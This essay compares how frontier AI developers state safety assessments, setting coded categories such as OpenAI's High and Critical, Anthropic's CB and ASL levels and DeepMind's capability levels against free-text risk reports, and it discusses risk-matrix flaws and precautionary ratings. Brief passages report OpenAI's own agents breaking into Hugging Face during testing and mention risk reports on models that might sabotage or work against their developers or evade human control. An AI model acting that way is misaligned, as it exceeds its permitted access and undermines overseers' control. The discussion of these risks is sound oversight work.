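# Fixed categories and free text in reporting AI safety assessments

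## What are the two ways of stating a safety assessment?

An AI safety assessment is a developer's judgement of how much serious harm one of its models could do, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their models for such dangers and publish their conclusions, which they word in two main ways.

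A coded category is a label from a fixed, published set in which each label has a stated criterion. For example, the criterion for OpenAI's "High" rating in biology is that the model can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Level 3" or a colour would work just as well as the word "High". A free-text statement is an assessment in the author's own words, and can be anything from a sentence to fifty pages long.

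An undefined rating word falls between a fixed category and free text. A word such as "low" or "very low" (Anthropic uses the latter) looks like a point on a scale but has no published definition. Readers can easily mistake it for a fixed category, because "low" suggests that there are also "medium" and "high" levels, with thresholds between them. If the developer has not published the thresholds, each reader has to decide where they are. A word that was once a fixed category can also lose its definition. "Low" was a level in OpenAI's own scheme until the company removed it in April 2025, so an OpenAI author who wrote "low" in May 2025 was using an ordinary adjective.

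### Where the assessments appear

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tracks, what its capability thresholds are, and what it does when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company is now rewriting the document, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026). Regulators are an important audience for safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers,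 notes that legislation now draws on them. OpenAI says it wants the trust of the public, governments and "industry peers".

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. It grew out of the model card, a short note on what a model is for and how well it performs, and some system cards have become very long. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a close reading of eight release documents, reports that Anthropic's card for Claude 4 runs to 124 pages. Journalists, researchers, regulators and business customers all use the cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) takes the customers' point of view. A firm that wants to build on a model checks the card for uses the developer rules out, accuracy on the topics it cares about, and known weaknesses it will have to guard against itself. The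 cards follow no standard structure, so it is hard for such a firm to compare products.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, commits it to publishing one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus any used internally that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It ends with an overall judgment, including whether the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Other laboratories have reason to read it closely. Anthropic also has reason to read theirs, because under certain conditions it promises to match its competitors' safety measures as far as it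 can determine what they are.

### From test to reader

A developer judges its test results and publishes a statement, and a reader forms a belief from that statement and acts on it. In August 2026, OpenAI went from tests to publication within days. Based on internal tests of its model Astra and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top of its scale. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Some weeks later, after further tests, it settled on a rating of "Critical", which *Path to Astra* (2026) explained in a sentence of plain English.

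An assessment can lose information before anyone at the company has formed a view, because a score depends on how the tester asks the question. OpenAI's report on its model o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with a single correct answer to pick, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare the results and suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. The question sets differed slightly, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but someone with only the o3 report could reasonably have concluded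 that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

To get from a score to a judgement one needs something to compare it with. Google DeepMind reported the biology and chemistry scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro next to those of earlier Gemini models and nothing else. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model came out ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one of the tests the experts had sat a harder version, which flatters the model.)

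Even with good comparisons, the developer has discretion. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An outsider would want to know how close the decision was and what would have changed it. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated concretely what evidence would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. Stating this is one of 28 items on the checklist they used, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which McCaslin and others wrote because model reports often give outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test.

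A published assessment can leave out part of the judgement behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to withhold details, for instance to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous information from spreading. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with it. Summary ratings also lose information. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because the overall rating was the highest score in any area. Only persuasion had scored medium, but someone who saw just the overall rating might have supposed that the bioweapons risk was medium too. Samadi, who discusses the case, argues that readers may remember such a label and forget the method that produced it. This is plausible, though the argument is based on a study of documents rather than observation of readers.

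Readers also bring their own expectations. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework gave many people the impression that the company would halt development, alone if necessary, when its safeguards fell short. The person who led the 2026 rewrite conceded in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that this impression had been easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says the company broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Anthropic's new text partly supports him, since it describes the old policy as a commitment to bring risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The dispute is about a policy rather than a verdict on a model, but it clearly shows people acting on a meaning that Anthropic later qualified.

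### One result in three forms

In an invented case, a developer gives a new model 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, and it gets 46 right. Virologists average 40, and the developer's previous model got 31. The developer then recruits 40 people with no specialist training and asks each to write a protocol for growing a harmless virus. Of the 20 who use the model, 7 produce a protocol that examiners judge workable, compared with 4 of the 20 who use only a search engine. With groups this small, a gap of three or more people in either direction would appear in more than a third of such trials even if the model gave no help.

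The developer's framework has a biology scale for models without their safeguards. At Level 1, a model helps a novice towards a known biological weapon no more than a search engine does. At Level 2, it gives meaningful help, or the developer cannot exclude that it does, and the developer must add filters before release. At Level 3, it helps an expert to create a new kind of weapon. The developer could now publish any of these:

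> Biology: Level 2.

> The biological risk from this model is low.

> The model answered 46 of 100 troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 40 for virologists and 31 for our previous model. In a trial with 40 novices, 7 of 20 succeeded with the model and 4 of 20 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. We do not think the model would enable a novice to make a working weapon, but we tested for only two weeks, and a more patient user might get further. The released version has filters that stopped most dangerous requests in our tests. A clear difference in a larger trial would change our view.

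All of them are honest. They leave a reader with very different things in hand:

| What the reader wants to know | "Level 2" | "Low" | The paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which published criterion applies? | Yes, by looking it up | No | No |
| Does the verdict count the safeguards? | Yes: it leaves them out | No | Yes: it treats them separately |
| Did tests show the danger, or could the developer just not exclude it? | No | No | Yes |
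| How does the model compare with experts and with its predecessor? | No | No | Yes |
| What must the developer do next? | Yes: add filters | No | No |
| What evidence would change the verdict? | Only in outline, from the criteria | No | Yes |
| How likely is serious harm? | No | Only vaguely | Only vaguely |

"Level 2" sounds more alarming than "low", although both come from the same facts. The code describes the model without its filters, while "low" presumably describes the released product with its filters on, though readers can't tell that from the sentence. The code also covers both demonstrated dangers and unresolved doubts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because of such a doubt. It had not determined that the model had crossed a threshold, but it could not rule this out. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell this kind of precautionary classification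 from a finding that the model crossed the threshold.

The paragraph gives far more information, but it is harder to understand because the reader has to know why 7 against 4 is weak evidence. It is also vague in places. "We do not think" could mean 60% confidence or 99%, and "most dangerous requests" could mean 55 in 100 or 99.

### The case for each form

Codes are useful for comparing models and deciding how to act on an assessment. A regulator reviewing thirty models can sort them by code in a minute. A journalist can see that a company's models moved from one level to the next within a year. Most importantly, a developer can tie a code to a duty before it knows which model will trigger it. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it deploys a "High" model, and during development for a "Critical" one. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they played no part in how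 it ran the scheme. However, each company writes its own scale, so codes can reliably sort models only within one company's list. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving known AI safety hazards shared identifiers, like the CVE numbers that security staff everywhere use to refer to the same software flaw.

The case for free text is strongest when the developer does not yet know what to measure. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show whether a future model has passed a threshold. It used to define future safety levels by lists of required controls, found the lists "overly rigid", and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. In an argument, the developer can state conditions (safe with these filters, for these users), give reasons that a critic can attack, and express doubt. Anthropic also admits a drawback, which is that one party's idea of a good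 risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

A rating word is quick to read, and an author can use it to rank one risk below another without having a defensible number or boundary. That may be enough within a single document, provided the same author used all the rating words consistently.

Four qualities matter in judging these forms. Shared meaning is how closely the author and different readers agree on what a statement means. Information carried is how much a reader can learn from the statement about the evidence and the doubt about it. Usefulness for decisions is whether a regulator or customer can act on the statement, or a rule can be applied to it, as it stands. Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is for an author with a stake in the answer to slant the statement without writing anything false.

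A published definition helps readers understand a category in the same way, but does not guarantee that they will. Reed and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score model reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or not satisfying each item on their checklist. They found that scoring still took subjective judgement, and they settled a few disagreements by majority vote. A published definition does let readers identify unclear wording, which they cannot do for a label such as "low" if its boundaries are not defined. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research after readers pointed out unclear language in it.

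Manipulation also works differently in each form. To get Level 1, the invented developer would have to change the tests, for example by choosing an easier question format in which the new and old models score alike. In the paragraph, it could leave out the jump from 31 to 46. It could write "low" without changing the tests or leaving out the result.

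## Which fixed categories do AI developers use?

The invented developer in the example graded its model without safeguards, but not all real companies do that. A developer can grade capability, which is what a model could help someone do if it had no safeguards. It can grade remaining risk, which is the danger left after filters, monitoring and security are in place. Or it can grade protection, which is how strong the safeguards have to be.

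OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now grade capability. Anthropic also has numbered protection levels, and OpenAI used to grade the risk remaining after safeguards. These grades measure different things, so they can differ for the same model and all be correct. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a known nerve agent, but filters block nearly every attempt and the developer guards the model's files well enough to keep out criminal gangs. The model's capability grade would be alarming, its remaining-risk grade would be mild, and its protection grade would describe the filters and file security.

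### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's current scale comes from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. It has two levels, High and Critical, which apply to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up new routes.

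Each area has its own criteria. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI bases the High rating on how much a model helps a person beyond the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline predates ChatGPT, a model can be rated High even if rival chatbots already give the same help. A model is rated Critical if it lets an expert develop a new threat comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous, such as anthrax and smallpox. It is also rated Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete every step of producing a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement.

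In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that attackers could use in practice. It counts as Critical if it can develop, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack from only a broad goal.

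OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an AI research scientist better than any human or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

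A High rating has different consequences in different areas. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis of version 2, the rating always requires security controls, which make the model harder to steal. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. In cybersecurity, it must have those and probably also safeguards against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI uses it widely in-house. In self-improvement, a High rating requires only security controls.

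The forum analysis also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model rated Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had worked out what safeguards the model needed. This remained theoretical until August 2026, when the doubt about Astra's cyber capability arose. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. It judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a human steering it at every stage. The post also described the stronger safeguards OpenAI would use for the release.

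The category was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's urgency to both the evidence on Astra and the break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during testing, before any release, whereas most of the duties attached to High under the 2025 framework begin at release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, in internal use and after public release. As of mid-November, the published levels were still those of April 2025.

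### How OpenAI lost "Low" and "Medium"

OpenAI's first scale, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Each model received two scores per area, one before mitigations and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after mitigation were Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if they were High or below.

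On paper, "Medium" was the highest score at which OpenAI could release a product to the public. When OpenAI dropped the lower levels as unused, it added that the two it kept would each map to a specific commitment. This makes sense for a scale of capability, since a company that does nothing different at Medium than at Low doesn't need both levels. But the revision also removed the score after mitigation. OpenAI now rates the capability and then decides, yes or no, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Readers no longer get a grade for the danger that remains in the released product and learn only that OpenAI considered it low enough.

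The remaining categories, High and Critical, also changed meaning. In 2023, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a new biological threat. In the current version, enabling a new threat counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then rated Critical. The 2023 definition of Critical also covered a model that let anyone make a known weapon without training. The current definition omits that clause, so such a model would presumably be rated High.

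OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the scale and put them on a list of areas where it is still working out the threats and the tests. It also removed persuasion, which it now handles through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's ratings from 2024 and 2026 are therefore on different scales, even though some of the labels are the same.

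### Anthropic's thresholds and safety levels

Anthropic uses one set of labels for what AI can do (CB-1, CB-2 and the AI research threshold) and another for protection (ASL-2 and ASL-3, where ASL stands for AI Safety Level). The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

CB stands for chemical and biological. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic set the CB-1 threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In the February version, these could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and the people helped might be a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May, saying the new version would "better track the threat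 model of concern".

AI reaches the threshold for AI research when it doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 fit into one. In an earlier version, Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best model, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period. Two such years in one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. The 2026 version uses capabilities instead. Anthropic specified in April that the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall must double, and that doubling the productivity of researchers is not enough. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for chips, so capabilities could improve much less than twice as fast.

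A threshold like this is hard to attribute to any single model. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the finding rests on how fast its research is moving and on the models it expects to build, not on the behaviour of its existing models. In the card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. A reader who knew only that "the threshold is met" would probably assume that an existing model had passed a test.

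According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on one in Gizmodo, once the threshold is reached Anthropic has to consider broader monitoring of what models do, stronger computer security and more intensive testing for weaknesses. Anthropic only has to consider these measures, so the threshold appears to leave the company a good deal of choice.

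Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, modelling them loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. At first, it applied the numbers to models as well as to precautions. Since October 2024, an ASL has been a standard for safeguards. ASL-2 is the baseline for all of Anthropic's models. ASL-3 has two parts, one for deployment and one for security.

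The deployment part is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 described four layers: access that varied by user, real-time screening of requests and answers, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a rapid-response process for newly discovered ways around the filters. The security part is meant to protect the model's weights, the files needed to run a stolen copy, though not from every thief. Among insiders, it at first excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general.

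Version 2.2 of the policy, from the same month, linked the two sets of labels. Anthropic could release a model under ASL-2 if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If they had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and then confirm through a further assessment that the model didn't need stronger ones. It could also apply ASL-3 as a precaution, so the label "released under ASL-3" identified a model's protections but was only weak evidence of its capabilities.

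### Why Anthropic turned to argued reports

Version 3.0 loosened this link. It moved the notes on ASLs to an appendix and relies more on risk reports. Two weeks earlier, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had reported difficulty applying the old policy's threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It determined that the model did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". For this reason, Anthropic had promised since the previous model to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

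When it announced the new version, Anthropic made a similar point about biology. Its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them was not good evidence that the risk was high either, and a proper laboratory trial took so long that a stronger model had arrived by the time it finished. The company had hoped that thresholds would produce agreement about when a danger had arrived, but in a wide range of cases nobody could say for sure.

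Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that some safeguards the old policy would have required at higher levels were very hard for one company to achieve alone. These are reasons to promise less, but they don't bear on whether a category or an argument is the better way to report a result. The point about ambiguous tests doesn't depend on them either. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

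Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the alternative. Its case about models that might work against their developers rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Later ones cover whether safeguards would catch the harm and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats. The report also includes a section on limitations and Claude's own review of the assessment. Its grades are ordinary words such as "low" and "unlikely". A critic can dispute each of the eight claims separately, which isn't possible with a single label such as "ASL-3". But this case, which is only one part of the report, takes around sixty pages to set out.

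### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April. Its main category, like OpenAI's, is a grade of capability. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if the developer took no additional measures.

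The September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has critical capability levels (CCLs) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. It also has levels for AI research and for models that might evade human control. A model reaches the weapons CCL if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The manipulation CCL covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

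Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). If a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and reviews it before release. Each CCL also has a recommended level of security for the model's weights. Google DeepMind (2025) said it sharpened its CCL definitions in September to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance, and that it continued to apply some safeguards before a model reached any CCL.

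A scale with only critical levels gives little information about capabilities below them. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) alongside the CCLs in certain domains. OpenAI had done the opposite a year earlier, when it cut its scale to the two levels that triggered duties. TCLs are levels within an area of danger, whereas OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are whole areas.

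*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the TCLs and a new security standard, Level 2+, as improvements. It calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. Adding a level doesn't address that criticism, because the company still decides whether a model has reached it.

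### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had three risk levels, Moderate, High and Critical, and it took mitigations into account. A model was Critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development. A High model gave significant help towards such a scenario without making it possible, and Meta would keep it in-house until it had reduced the risk to Moderate. A High rating therefore meant that Meta had not released the model, whereas OpenAI sold access to models it rated High.

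xAI, Elon Musk's company, chose a number. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it set itself the target that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on topics such as biological weapons. An outsider with the same questions could check this in an afternoon. However, it measures how well a model refuses, and someone who reads that a model met the target still doesn't know how much damage the answers that slip through could do.

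### Biological and chemical weapons side by side

The table shortens the criteria. It uses the February 2026 wording for CB-1 and the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind's level.

| Category | What a model or safeguard must do to qualify | What it grades | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating a known threat | Capability | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before outside release |
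| OpenAI: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved | Capability | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has defined them |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | Capability | Protections of the ASL-3 kind, and treatment in risk reports |
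| Anthropic: CB-2 | Significantly help to produce novel weapons (threshold revised in May 2026) | Capability | Treatment in risk reports, with a stronger case for the safeguards |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 | Withstand persistent misuse, and protect the weights from most thieves | Protection | It is itself the response |
| Google DeepMind: CCL for weapons | Give actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Capability | A safety case before release, and a recommended security level |
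| Meta: High (2025) | Give significant help towards a catastrophic scenario without making it possible | Remaining risk | No release until the risk is Moderate |

The two closest categories are OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1. In both, the person receiving help has some technical education but no expertise, and the weapon is of a known kind. But OpenAI asks whether the person can create the threat, while Anthropic also asks whether they can use it and whether the result could be catastrophic. A model that helped someone make a small amount of a known poison, but not spread it, might therefore be High at OpenAI and below CB-1 at Anthropic.

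"Critical" is the label most likely to mislead. At OpenAI, it is the higher of two levels, and in biology it covers models that could help experts develop new weapons or could make weapons without human involvement. Google DeepMind uses the word in the name of every Critical Capability Level (CCL). Its CCL for weapons concerns help to actors with limited resources, which makes it closer to OpenAI's High level. It also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which the other two companies' current categories for this domain exclude. News stories could report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model at a "critical" level, even if the two models had very different capabilities.

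The companies' thresholds are easier to compare in AI research, where they are partly expressed as rates of progress. Anthropic's threshold is double the 2018 to 2024 pace. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also gave a doubling as its example of a substantial acceleration, measured against 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's speed test for Critical is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for months. If AI progress became three times as fast, Anthropic would have passed its threshold and Google DeepMind would probably have reached a CCL, but OpenAI would not have reached Critical on this test.

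## What do fixed categories leave unclear?

A label doesn't show where in the category a model falls, even to someone who knows which company's scale it comes from and has looked up the criterion. The model may have only just qualified, or it may be close to the next level.

### Large and small risks with the same rating

Most of the theory on what fixed categories leave unclear comes from work on risk matrices. A risk matrix is a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high", or a colour from green to red. Organisations use them for problems ranging from terrorism to road building. Cox (2008) examined them mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason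 is that hazards of very different sizes can get the same rating, which he calls range compression.

A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose two of its probability bands meet at 1%, and one of its severity bands runs from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths:

| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Probability band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 9,000 | 81 | Below 1% |
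| B | 1.1% | 1,100 | 12 | Above 1% |

B gets the higher rating because its slightly higher probability puts it in a higher probability band. A's expected death toll is nearly seven times as large, but the difference in deaths doesn't affect the rating because both hazards are in the same severity band.

Moving the lines would fix this pair but create others like it. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains why. Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a less probable hazard must be more severe to have the same expected harm. The lines between cells are vertical or horizontal, so the curve always cuts through cells. Where it passes through neighbouring cells with different ratings, some hazards in the lower-rated cell have greater expected harm than some in the higher-rated one.

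Cox then asked what a matrix could still guarantee. He required that every red hazard be larger than every green one, and that a hazard growing steadily in probability and severity pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. He also wanted hazards of equal size to get the same colour, at least for red and green. Only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 grid meets these conditions. The top right cell is red, the whole left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. A hazard in the lowest probability band is therefore green however severe it is, which is awkward for AI, where much of the concern is over unlikely events with enormous consequences.

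Risk matrices do worst when the more likely hazards are less severe. For example, a 2×2 matrix might split probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5. If the two numbers always add up to 0.75, a hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated "low" because both numbers are below 0.5, while one with probability 0.15 and severity 0.6 is rated "medium". But multiplying probability by severity gives 0.14 for the "low" hazard and 0.09 for the "medium" one. The matrix also misorders every other pair of a "low" and a "medium" hazard here, so tossing a coin would work better, which is why Cox describes matrices as "worse than useless" in some cases of this kind.

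OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grade capability on a single scale, which avoids the errors of crossing two scales in a grid but doesn't avoid range compression. OpenAI's High in biology and chemistry could cover both help with a nerve agent, which harms the people exposed to it, and help with a contagious virus, which could spread around the world. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with matrices and would replace them with fully quantitative methods. Numbers would deal with compression, but a developer would need a defensible estimate of the probability of disaster, which is hard to get from test scores.

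### Results close to a line

OpenAI's GPT-4o barely reached its "medium" rating for persuasion. OpenAI had the model write articles and chat with people about political topics, and compared the effect on people's opinions with that of articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human material, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. This put the text version "marginally" into the medium category under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

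The voice version's rating stayed at Low. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model "borderline medium" for persuasion. The scale had no borderline level, and the model's overall rating became "medium". Registering the thresholds in advance was good practice because it kept OpenAI from moving them to suit the result. But a result this close to a threshold depends partly on luck. With slightly different participants, the model might have won two or four of the twelve comparisons instead of three.

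The boundary between two categories can also separate models that are nearly alike. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex*, the system card for a programming model, states that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the successor as High, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three tests behind that decision: hacking contests, a set of flawed web applications to break into, and attacks on a simulated network.

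The new model only matched the old one in the hacking contests. On the web applications, it scored 90% and the old model scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI said the older model had not been consistent enough for High, whereas the new one was the first to reach the required score on all three tests.

The security firm Irregular also tested the new model and found it "materially similar" to its predecessor, though Irregular ran the older models with different software, so the comparison is a little rough. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the new model solved 86% of the network security tasks but completed none of the longer, multi-stage attack scenarios. A reader who saw only the labels would have guessed at a much bigger change, though this doesn't make OpenAI's decision wrong, since a developer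 has to draw the line somewhere.

### How boundaries affect readers

Labels and boundary lines do help people use numbers. *Bringing Meaning to Numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2009) presented four studies of health decisions. Participants saw graphs with figures on the quality of care, some of which had boundary lines and labels to mark which values were good or bad. With these aids, people made more use of the figures, and those who were less comfortable with numbers relied less on feelings that had nothing to do with the choice. This is an argument for codes, because few readers know what to make of 46 correct answers out of 100, and "Level 2" gives them somewhere to start.

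People also exaggerate the difference between two values that fall into different categories, according to *Categorization of Continuous Attributes*, a study of how people choose between options. The effect persisted when participants had a hint that the categories carried little information, and when they had an incentive to think carefully. A note explaining that GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex are much alike might therefore not undo the impression of difference that their labels create.

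People may also assume that the steps between numbered levels are equal. The British government's National Risk Register has five bands of likelihood, each covering chances five times as high as the band below, but its 2017 edition numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) used two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, to test whether other designs would work better. In the first, they randomly assigned people to one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text and asked them to compare flood risks. The second added labels that grew with the risk, following the pattern 1, 5, 25.

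The growing labels helped people understand the matrix, but the matrices were not always better than the text. The experiments were about floods and the participants were members of the public, so the results may not hold for specialists reading about AI. Still, a reader who sees ASL-2 and ASL-3 cannot tell from the numbers whether ASL-3 is slightly or many times stricter.

### Shown, or not ruled out

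The "High" label on GPT-5.3-Codex also leaves unclear whether the model met the criterion, and OpenAI did not claim that it had. OpenAI had set a minimum score, which it calls a canary threshold, on each of the three tests. It treats a model that misses any of these scores as not High. Reaching all of them means a model might be High, but OpenAI described even excellent results as "necessary but not sufficient", partly because its simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. GPT-5.3-Codex reached every threshold, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the label and the safeguards as a precaution.

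The doubt was lost almost immediately, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on social media that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported his post alongside the company's statement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

OpenAI had already made a precautionary classification in biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left this doubt out of its headline, though its first sentence included "might". OpenAI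 used nearly the same wording for its next major model in *GPT-5*, and continued to treat later models in the series as High.

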